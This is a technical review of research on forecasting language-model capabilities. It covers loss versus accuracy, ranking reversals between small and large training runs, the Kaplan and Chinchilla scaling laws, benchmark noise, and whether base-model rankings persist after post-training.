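The loss on a correct answer depends only on the probability the model gives that answer. Multiple-choice accuracy also depends on whether any wrong answer gets a higher probability. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a major reason accuracy is harder to predict than loss.

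They give the example of a question with four options, where the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right one. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it gives one wrong option more than 0.4, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the right answer is 0.92 in both cases.

The same thing can happen as a model improves. Here are four invented checkpoints answering one question, whose correct answer is A:

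| Checkpoint | A | B | C | D | Loss on A | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.08 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.97 | No |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.87 | No |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.78 | Yes |

The probability of the right answer rises and the loss falls, both steadily. But the model learns that C and D are implausible before it learns to tell A from B, so it gets the question right, then wrong twice, then right again.

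Accuracy on a benchmark can jump if many questions change from wrong to right at about the same time. A model answers a question correctly when the logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the most likely wrong answer's probability is above zero. Suppose that this log ratio follows a normal distribution across questions and that training raises its average from −0.2 to 0.2. Accuracy then rises from 42% to 58% if the standard deviation is 1, but from 2% to 98% if it is 0.1 because the questions are all about equally hard for the model.

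Using more questions does not remove the problem. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 on every question, accuracy could be 100%, 0% or anything between, depending on how the model divides the other 0.6 among the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability on the wrong answers could vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the right one.

They measured the effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute on about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the percentage was lower still for accuracy. A smoother score that gives the model partial credit for being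 nearly right did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Many researchers therefore measure bits per byte on the correct answer, which ignores the wrong options. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) varied the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, and found that bits per byte gave smoother curves than accuracy. Where the task curves were smooth enough to show a clear best batch size, it was close to the one with the lowest loss on ordinary text.

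But a smooth measurement can hide that a model is still failing. One of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on the correct answers followed the predicted curve well. A developer who wants to predict accuracy still has to find out when a lower loss on the correct answers starts to raise accuracy.

### Scoring a model on expert solutions

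*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how well a model predicts a written solution to the task itself. The model reads a problem and an expert's worked solution, and the software records the model's next-token predictions at each token. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer, and a model too weak to solve the problem can still assign high probability to the expert's steps.

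They compute ten statistics for each token, such as the model's uncertainty or whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices. They then average each one in eight ways, giving more weight to rare tokens, for example, or to places where the model was unsure. The score for a solution is

score = Σ(weight × statistic) / Σ(weight)

with the sum running over its tokens. If four tokens have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the model's top five choices include all but the last, the score is 9/10. In total there are 80 possible scores. In the experiments the "experts" were strong language models, and Patel and colleagues did not remove solutions that reached a wrong answer.

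Patel and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of decision, one of which was ranking 18 finished reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. A weighted combination of the 80 scores had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' real results, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. The best single score, chosen without using the target tests, had a correlation of 0.54. To find the weights, they used the real results of 60% of the models on four other tests. The method therefore used much more information than the ranking by loss, and a developer without such results could not use it in this form.

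Another experiment tested ways to choose training data, where loss is least dependable. The researchers trained models of 4 to 90 million parameters on the 25 datasets from *DataDecide* and tried to predict which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by its average result on ten fairly simple multiple-choice tests. Their best score was right for more than 85% of pairs and used about one hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Ranking the datasets by the small models' benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do equally well. The 85% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best of 80 scores after seeing how each one did, and the top score may have done well partly by chance. They also did not try to choose data for harder reasoning tasks.

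The third experiment followed a single training run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Their forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points over ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 points for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on compute.

The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. Its predictions were off by 0.3 points on HellaSwag, compared with 9.4 for loss, but they were off by 4.9 points on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, compared with only 0.1 for loss. None of the 80 scores was best for every purpose, so a team would have to choose one using tasks whose results it already knows. Patel and colleagues have not tested the method on open-ended writing, very long documents or tasks in which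 a model acts as an agent.

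## Do the winners of small training runs still win at full size?

Small training runs usually pick the better candidate, but some winners lose their lead as models grow. A laboratory choosing among datasets or designs trains a small model with each and ranks the results. The method that takes the least compute is to assume the ranking will hold at full size. Another method uses more compute to train models of several sizes for each candidate, fits a scaling law to each candidate's results, and chooses the candidate with the best predicted full-size result.

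### How two loss curves cross

A ranking made at one size is wrong when a candidate that starts behind improves faster. Suppose that designs P and Q have these losses, where n is the number of parameters in millions:

P: L = 1.7 + 4.0/n^0.25

Q: L = 1.7 + 5.4/n^0.30

Q has the larger constant, so its loss starts higher, but it also has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster. The two losses are equal when 4.0/n^0.25 = 5.4/n^0.30. Rearranging gives n^0.05 = 5.4/4.0 = 1.35, so n = 1.35^20, or about 404 million parameters.

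| Parameters | Loss of P | Loss of Q | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.95 | 4.41 | P |
| 100 million | 2.96 | 3.06 | P |
| 404 million | 2.59 | 2.59 | Tie |
| 1 billion | 2.41 | 2.38 | Q |
| 10 billion | 2.10 | 2.04 | Q |

A laboratory that tests only at 100 million parameters will choose P and get the worse large model. If it also tests at 10 million, it will see P's lead shrink from 0.46 to 0.09 as the models grow, which is a good reason to run a larger test before deciding.

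Predicting where the curves will cross is much harder. If Q's exponent were 0.29 instead of 0.30, and nothing else changed, they would cross at 1.8 billion parameters. With an exponent of 0.31, they would cross at 149 million.

### Reversals in real training runs

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found a reversal of this kind when they tested how many times to repeat a scarce collection of text. They took 100 million tokens of the scarce text and mixed in enough general web text to keep the scarce text at 80% of training, so more repetitions also meant a longer run.

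On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, models with 50 million parameters did better with 16 repetitions than with 8. At 80 million parameters, 8 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.10 nats. At 520 million, the gap was about 0.5 nats, and 8 repetitions gave the lower loss in all twelve pairs of runs while using half as many tokens. In Wang and Kanamori's model, longer training lowers the loss, but repeating the same text eventually raises the loss on new text, and this harm grows faster with model size than the benefit does.

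Their remedy is to carry several candidates forward. For medical and legal text, they measured how far each of seven repetition counts fell short of the best one at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, and projected those gaps to 520 million. They kept the three most promising counts for each kind of text. Both shortlists contained the count that was best at 520 million, whereas the top three at 80 million did not. They estimate that using the shortlists would cost 66% less than training all seven candidates at the larger size.

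Optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training, can also lose their advantage as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares ten of them with AdamW, the usual choice. At 130 million parameters, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as many tokens as the best alternative to reach the same loss. At 1.2 billion, it needed only about 1.1 times as many. Scaling laws fitted to these runs predict that Muon, one of the best alternatives, will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, a size the paper does not test.

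The length of training also mattered. Muon was the best optimiser in shorter runs, but the optimisers Soap and Kron overtook it when the models trained on 160 tokens per parameter. The ranking could also change during a run, as the learning rate fell towards the end. A laboratory that compares unfinished runs to save money can therefore pick the wrong optimiser even if the model's size stays the same.

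### Why two famous scaling laws disagreed

Results from small runs once led much of the field to train models too large for their data. With a fixed compute budget C, a developer can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. The best number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to C^a, and researchers disagreed about the exponent a.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that a was 0.73. They also found that loss fell smoothly as models grew. It was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so ten times as many parameters reduced it by about 16%. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this result was influential because the pattern held over many orders of magnitude, which suggested that researchers could use small models to predict the loss of large ones.

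In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the exponent a at 0.5. With 100 times more compute, a developer using Kaplan's figure would train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times as many tokens, while one using Hoffmann's would increase both tenfold. Hoffmann's team used its estimate to train Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's original method, which gives an even higher exponent before a later adjustment for batch size, and corrected it one step at a time. These are their results on one of two datasets:

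| Method | Estimate of a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Most of these errors affected small models more than large ones. The omitted last layer accounted for roughly 10% of the computation in the larger models but 90% in the smallest. The warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, more than some small models should have trained on in total. These errors changed the exponent because their effect varied with model size. An error that raised every model's compute by the same percentage would have left it unchanged.

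Hoffmann's team had suspected that learning-rate decay explained why their exponent differed from Kaplan's, but it turned out to matter little. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute more of the difference to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large part of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study using small models and Kaplan's way of counting, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

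### How much tuning small models need

Lourie and colleagues argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small runs have a bad reputation mainly because they are poorly tuned. They fit scaling laws to small models and tested them on models with up to 268 million parameters. At each size, they tried many random configurations of the hyperparameters (settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate) and used the best results.

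With 4 configurations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, a law was clearly visible, but its predictions became accurate only with 256. The method of counting parameters made little difference by comparison.

Larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four random configurations at each size therefore has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. Smaller models will tend to look worse than they are, which makes the loss appear to fall faster with size than it does.

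A method can also win a comparison because it was tuned more carefully than the baseline. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Papers on several new optimisers had reported a similar speedup over AdamW, but much of that apparent speedup came from comparing them with a badly tuned baseline.

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach by comparing two transformer designs, a choice that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. The original transformer used post-norm, which applies normalisation after adding each block's output to its input. Most later models use pre-norm, which applies it before each block. The researchers tried 128 pre-norm configurations at each of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. For post-norm, they tried about 512 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest.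 They estimated that the whole search used about as much compute as four or five training runs at 1 billion parameters.

Pre-norm was easier to tune and had the better scaling law over the sizes tested, which agrees with current practice. But extrapolating the curves gave different winners depending on what was assumed about the irreducible loss (the E in the usual formula). Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design had its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both had the same one. The small models' losses were too far above the irreducible loss to show which assumption was right.

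Lourie and colleagues saw the same problem when they fitted one scaling law several times to separate samples of runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger sizes, and the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. They therefore advise against choosing a design on predicted loss alone, and would also consider which design is easier to tune and which does better at the sizes tested. That seems sensible, but it leaves room for judgement, and in this case the researchers already knew which design the field had chosen.

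### Choosing between datasets

Lourie and colleagues kept the training data fixed. *DataDecide*, the most extensive public test of using small runs to choose training data, compares 25 datasets. Magnusson and colleagues made them from popular collections of web text, using different mixes and filters. For each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, for 1,050 models in total. They then ranked the datasets by the largest models' average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

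Comparing results from 150-million-parameter models identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, using about 2% of the compute needed for a target model. Around 60 of the 300 pairs were still in the wrong order. Some of these may be impossible to rank reliably. For some datasets, accuracy on most tasks varied between 1-billion-parameter runs with a standard deviation of up to two points, so even an average of three runs can put two similar datasets in the wrong order.

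Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes. None led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size with the same compute. Scaling laws can in principle detect a crossing, but the standard version missed the true accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar datasets. Task scores also often don't follow a smooth curve, as Lourie, Hu and Cho found.

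How well small runs predicted full-size results depended heavily on the benchmark and the score used. On ARC-Easy, results from very small models were enough to rank the datasets, while on BoolQ even those from fairly large models predicted the ranking little better than chance. At small sizes, the probability a model assigned to the correct answer usually predicted the ranking at least as well as its accuracy did. On two programming benchmarks, switching to this probability raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%, even though the target was still the large models' success rate. It did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. Closer to full size, accuracy became the better predictor.

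In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues object that *DataDecide* used the same hyperparameters for every dataset at a given model size. A laboratory tunes the full-size model's hyperparameters to the dataset it has chosen, so it wants to know which dataset will be best after tuning. In one of their experiments, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of a web dataset and a version of it with more duplicates removed.

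They explain this by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on held-out text by about

−η·a + (η²/2)·b

where a measures how well the training data pushes the model in the direction that helps on the held-out text, and b measures how much the step overshoots. Say that dataset P has a = 3 and b = 80, and dataset Q has a = 2 and b = 20. With η = 0.01, P lowers the loss by 0.026 and Q by 0.019. With η = 0.05, P lowers it by 0.050 and Q by 0.075, so Q now looks better.

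Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that a determines the ranking. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each. Lowering the rate raised the rank correlation between small and large models from below 0.75 to above 0.92. Most of these results are based on loss on one collection of text, and a low learning rate mainly favors data that resembles that text. This is less of a concern because the method also improved choices judged by the average of five benchmarks, but a laboratory would still need to choose its held-out text carefully.

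### Signal and noise in benchmarks

A small run can also give the wrong answer because the benchmark cannot tell the candidates apart. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compare how widely a benchmark spreads the models with how much a score fluctuates during training:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over a model's last few checkpoints / average score

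signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The signal is the spread of scores among models trained with similar compute, and the noise is how much each model's score fluctuates between checkpoints. For example, if 25 models score between 40 and 46, and each one's score fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is 6 / 0.3 = 20. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the ratio is only 4. Measuring fluctuations between checkpoints requires no extra training runs, and across benchmarks these fluctuations closely tracked the variation between runs with different seeds.

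Heineman and colleagues used the *DataDecide* models and found a correlation of 0.79 between a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio and its decision accuracy, so the ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. Signal or noise alone predicted decision accuracy poorly. A team should calculate the ratio for its own candidate datasets, because datasets that are similar to each other will produce less signal than the varied ones in *DataDecide*.

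Replacing the usual scores with bits per byte on the correct answers raised the ratio on most benchmarks. The table shows the ratio for 1-billion-parameter models and how well 150-million-parameter models predicted their order:

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
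| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 | 29.0 | 60% | 62% |

These improvements come partly from changing the target. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same score for small and large models, so the 77% on GSM8K measures how well bits per byte in small models predicted bits per byte in large ones. It does not show that small-model results could predict which large model would solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues had found the same limit on mathematics, where predictions improved only when they also changed the score being predicted.

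Removing noisy questions also helped. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the whole benchmark. Averaging each model's score over several checkpoints raised it by 2.4 points for the average of 30 tasks, but usually by less than one point for a single task.

### Poor experiments and real reversals

Much of the unreliability of small runs comes from how researchers run and score them. The clearest evidence is the programming results in *DataDecide*, where changing the score made the same small models much better at predicting the same target. Scores based on expert solutions also support this, since Patel and colleagues used them to rank *DataDecide*'s datasets well with even smaller models.

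But better experiments will not remove every reversal. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser carefully and still saw its advantage shrink with size. Wang and Kanamori got the same result with every seed. On SQuAD, a reading benchmark, small models still predicted poorly which dataset would be better for large models, even though the signal-to-noise ratio in the large models was high. The ranking of the datasets may really change with size on that task, or the small models may be too weak at it to show which dataset is better.

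According to Wang and Kanamori, a ranking reverses when the trailing candidate's extra improvement from scaling up exceeds the leader's original lead. Suppose that candidate P leads Q by 0.10 nats at a small size, and that moving to a large model lowers P's loss by 0.80 and Q's by 0.95. Q improves by 0.15 more than P, so it ends up ahead by 0.05. Repeating the small runs gives a better estimate of the 0.10 lead, but not of the 0.15 difference in improvement. Estimating that difference requires runs at other sizes, so a laboratory should test its leading candidates at more than one size and keep the runners-up when the gap is closing.

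It is still uncertain whether such a check works across much larger gaps in model size. The target models in *DataDecide* were about eight times larger than its 150-million-parameter models. The Olmo team chose the data mix for its 32-billion-parameter model using trial models about a thousand times smaller, and nobody has trained dozens of models at 32 billion parameters to find out how often such choices are right.

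## Does the best base model stay the best after post-training?

Large differences in quality between base models usually persist after post-training, but small ones often do not. Developers usually have to choose among several base models of the same size that differ only slightly in quality. They can afford to turn only one into an assistant, so they must choose before they know how well any of them will perform after post-training.

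### Fifty versions of one model

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the best base model stays the best after fine-tuning, using 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. They made the versions by continuing one model's pretraining for 100 billion tokens with different learning rates, data and training objectives. They then fine-tuned every version for three kinds of task: common-sense reasoning, answering questions using a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory. Perplexity was worse than a coin flip at predicting which of two versions would do better after fine-tuning.

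Before fine-tuning, they measured five proxies. Two were perplexities, one on next tokens and one on missing passages. The other three were few-shot scores, meaning the base model's accuracy on each kind of task when the prompt included a few worked examples. The table gives the share of the 1,225 pairs in which each proxy picked the version that did better after fine-tuning:

| Proxy | Common sense | With a document | From memory |
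|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on next tokens | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score, common sense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot score, with a document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

The few-shot from-memory test did slightly worse than chance at predicting fine-tuned models' from-memory results, while the few-shot document test was right 70% of the time. So a developer can't trust a proxy just because it resembles the target.

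Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from all five proxies which of two models would be better after fine-tuning. On models it had not seen, it was right for 75% of pairs on common sense, 73% on questions answered with a document and 75% on questions answered from memory. The document test alone was right for 69%, 72% and 68% of pairs from the same models. But training the classifier required fine-tuned results from 30 models, which a developer would have to pay for. The classifier worked better as a filter, since its top seven or eight models always included the best one.

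Some of the remaining errors probably matter little. On questions with a document, all 50 versions scored between 46.6 and 49.0 after fine-tuning, so many pairs were close to a tie.

### Why worse perplexity went with better results

The different training objectives explain part of perplexity's failure to predict results after fine-tuning. The version with the worst perplexity, 3.27, had trained only on filling in missing passages, yet it had the highest common-sense score after fine-tuning. Most developers use next-token prediction throughout, so they would not have to compare models trained on different objectives.

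But perplexity also did badly among versions with the same objective. The published results include 13 distinct versions trained only on next-token prediction. When these are compared in pairs, leaving out ties and one score that looks like a misprint, the version with lower perplexity did better on common sense in 29% of pairs, on answering questions with a document in 49%, and on answering from memory in 33%.

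The learning rate seems to be another cause. These five versions trained on next-token prediction with the same data, and differed only in learning rate:

| Learning rate | Perplexity | Common sense, fine-tuned | With a document, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.53 | 69.8 | 47.3 |
| 0.00025 | 2.54 | 71.0 | 47.6 |
| 0.0005 | 2.56 | 70.5 | 47.9 |
| 0.00075 | 2.57 | 70.9 | 48.4 |
| 0.001 | 2.58 | 70.9 | 48.4 |

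A developer who picked the version with the lowest perplexity would get the lowest score in both columns. The differences are small, but under most of the other objectives, higher learning rates also tended to come with worse perplexity and better fine-tuned scores.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models pretrained with a higher peak learning rate, or with a shorter final phase in which the rate falls, kept more of their earlier abilities while learning a new task, even when these settings made the pretraining loss worse.

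### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Training a base model for longer normally improves it, but can make the assistant built from it worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, though, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall it was about as good as the fine-tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, which had half as much training.

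They call this catastrophic overtraining. To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, for different lengths of time, then added the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters. The noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than this damage grows, so extra training still helps the model after noise is added. Later, the damage grows faster than the base model improves, so extra training makes the noisy model worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect as noise.

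Springer and colleagues also worked this out for a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, the strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the network's loss by σ². With random noise of size γ added to the parameters, learning the same feature changes the loss by at least

(2dγ² − σ)·σ

where d is the number of inputs. This is positive once σ is smaller than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 0.4 lowers the loss of the undisturbed network by 0.16 but raises the loss of the disturbed one by at least 0.04. The last and weakest features therefore improve the base model's score and make the modified model worse.

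A lower learning rate during fine-tuning does less damage, but it can also stop the model from learning the new task properly. Choosing the best learning rate for each small model eliminated the problem on some tasks but not others.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to the falling learning rate during pretraining. As it falls, the model settles into a sharper region, where changing the parameters raises the loss more steeply, so fine-tuning does more harm. In four 1-billion-parameter models, they confirmed that fine-tuning with a higher learning rate led to more forgetting, even when the models learned the new task equally well.

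Other researchers have partly replicated the overtraining result. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reproduced it at 60 million parameters. At 1 billion parameters, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found mixed evidence in *EvoLM*. They trained more than 100 models from scratch and took many of them through every stage up to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Doubling pretraining from 160 to 320 billion tokens raised the base model's average score from 52.3 to 52.5. After reinforcement learning, the model with the longer pretraining solved more mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts (49.0%, against 45.1% for the model with the shorter pretraining), but fewer problems that tested other kinds of reasoning (62.6% against 64.9%).

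Nobody has yet shown the effect in large models. Springer and colleagues did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, while the effect began in the smaller OLMo at about 2,500. The larger model might not be susceptible, or the effect might appear only after some 17 trillion tokens.

### Base models that look equal, or worse, and are not

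The effect of overtraining is fairly subtle, but Qi and colleagues also found cases where the base model's benchmark average was a much worse guide. In one case, an extra phase of pretraining on mathematical text lowered a model's average on general benchmarks. After identical fine-tuning, the model with this phase solved 19% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the model without it solved 6%. Mixing some general text into the phase raised the 19% to 21%. Because the general benchmarks did not test mathematics, a developer who chose the base model with the higher average would have rejected the one that became better at mathematics.

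The other case involved unfinished training runs. To save money, a researcher may take a checkpoint from the middle of a long run and treat it as a model that trained for a shorter time. Qi and colleagues compared such checkpoints with models that had completed a short run of the same length, then fine-tuned all of them on the same mathematics examples:

| Model | Base model's average score | Easiest competition problems solved in 16 attempts, after fine-tuning |
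|---|---|---|
| Complete run of 20 billion tokens | 46.4% | 17.9% |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion tokens | 46.1% | 11.4% |
| Complete run of 40 billion tokens | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion tokens | 49.1% | 9.4% |

At 40 billion tokens, the base models were 0.3 points apart, but after fine-tuning one solved almost twice as many problems as the other. The two complete runs had the opposite mismatch. One base model was three points better than the other but gained almost nothing after fine-tuning.

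The checkpoints did worse because their learning rate had not yet fallen. Qi and colleagues measured how well the models did at mathematics, while the research on sharpness measured how much models forgot in order to learn, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that a shorter final phase helps. It does complicate the evidence from OLMo-1B, whose checkpoints all came from one run and so had different learning rates. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in their own small models and still found overtraining.

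The same problem can recur between stages of post-training. Qi and colleagues found that repeating the fine-tuning examples many times improved mathematics scores at first but reduced the later gains from reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that high scores after supervised fine-tuning can mislead. In its tests on Qwen3 models, different fine-tuning datasets led to similar results after reinforcement learning. A developer who ranks candidates after fine-tuning may therefore be measuring differences that the next stage will remove.

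Across Qi and colleagues' post-trained models, the correlation between perplexity on held-out text and accuracy on reasoning tasks was close to zero. Post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to text in ways that have little to do with whether it solves problems. Because this result concerns the perplexity of post-trained models, it does not show whether a base model's loss predicts performance after post-training.

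An existing reward model's scores for the answers were a better proxy, with correlations of roughly 0.62 to 0.84 on most tasks. The researchers used the reward model only to grade answers, so these correlations may not hold for models trained to raise its score. The variants all came from one base model with 1 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on larger ones.

### Can a base model recognise a good answer?

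Few-shot tests work for questions with short, checkable answers, but people also ask assistants for advice, reports and stories. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* that base models' scores on MMLU and similar knowledge tests correlated only weakly with their instruction-tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against a checklist. A base model can know the facts and still not become good at giving complete, careful answers.

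Most base models cannot yet write such an answer, so Li and colleagues test whether they can recognise one. A strong language model writes an answer to meet every checklist item and revises it until it passes a second model's check. The first model then writes a degraded answer of about the same length that fails one to five chosen items and meets the rest. For example, if a doctor asks about treating cardiac arrest, the degraded answer might wrongly recommend replacing epinephrine with another drug but otherwise be correct.

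The base model is right about a pair if it gives the good answer a higher likelihood:

log p(good answer | question) > log p(degraded answer | question)

The base model gets a pair right when it assigns a higher log-likelihood to the good answer than to the degraded one, such as −412 versus −420. Its score is the share of pairs it gets right. The two answers have to match in length because a longer text usually has a lower likelihood, whatever its quality. In the experiments, the model saw both answers as options A and B, after two worked examples.

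Telling the degraded answers from the good ones also has to be the right difficulty. When the researchers only rewrote one passage of a good answer to introduce a mistake, a 30-billion-parameter model got 79% of pairs right and a 235-billion-parameter model got 81%. The edits were easy to spot, which made the test too easy to separate the small model from the large one.

Li and colleagues applied the method to 16 base models, with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and found that the scores had correlations above 0.9 with the instruction-tuned versions' scores on four benchmarks. But each developer had used its own post-training, and a developer that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too. The correlations therefore do not show how the base models would compare if they all received the same post-training.

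It would probably also be much lower among models of similar size. Some of the scores are hard to interpret too. Qwen2.5-7B was right on only 41% of the medical pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the test may partly measure whether a model can cope with the format.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal post-training by giving three base models the same reinforcement learning on medical questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B had scored 64% on the medical pairs, Qwen3-4B 54% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. After training, Qwen2.5-14B finished first and Qwen3-4B overtook the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The method predicted this order correctly, but with three models a random guess would do so one time in six. The result is still a reason not to choose a base model by size, since Qwen3 is the newer series and its smaller model started from better pretraining.

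For mathematics, a simpler proxy is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining and found that those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher one afterwards. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model sometimes produces, so it makes sense to measure how often it produces them. This evidence covers checkpoints of only one kind of model, and the proxy does not help with tasks where software cannot check the answer.

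### Giving every model the same preparation

Some models do well on a benchmark because their training included similar questions. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to remove this advantage by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it. They did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

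Without the extra training, the benchmarks often ranked the models differently. With it, the average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked about 87% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from about 76%. The correlation rose for 95% of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It rose even between tests of the same skill, with the average for mathematics going from 0.56 to 0.82.

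On a test of factual questions, Qwen1.5-14B originally ranked around 50th of the 61 models, behind the much older 774-million-parameter GPT-2. After both had trained on the same questions, Qwen1.5-14B ranked around 16th and GPT-2 around 56th. Qwen1.5-14B probably ranked low at first because it was unfamiliar with the test's question or answer format.

Disagreement between benchmarks shrank when the researchers changed the preparation, which is strong evidence that unequal preparation causes much of it. This also suggests why a base model's rank can change in post-training. If one model leads another only because it has practised a task's format, the other can catch up quickly. Unequal preparation does not explain all of the disagreement, though, since benchmarks still disagreed on about 13% of pairs.

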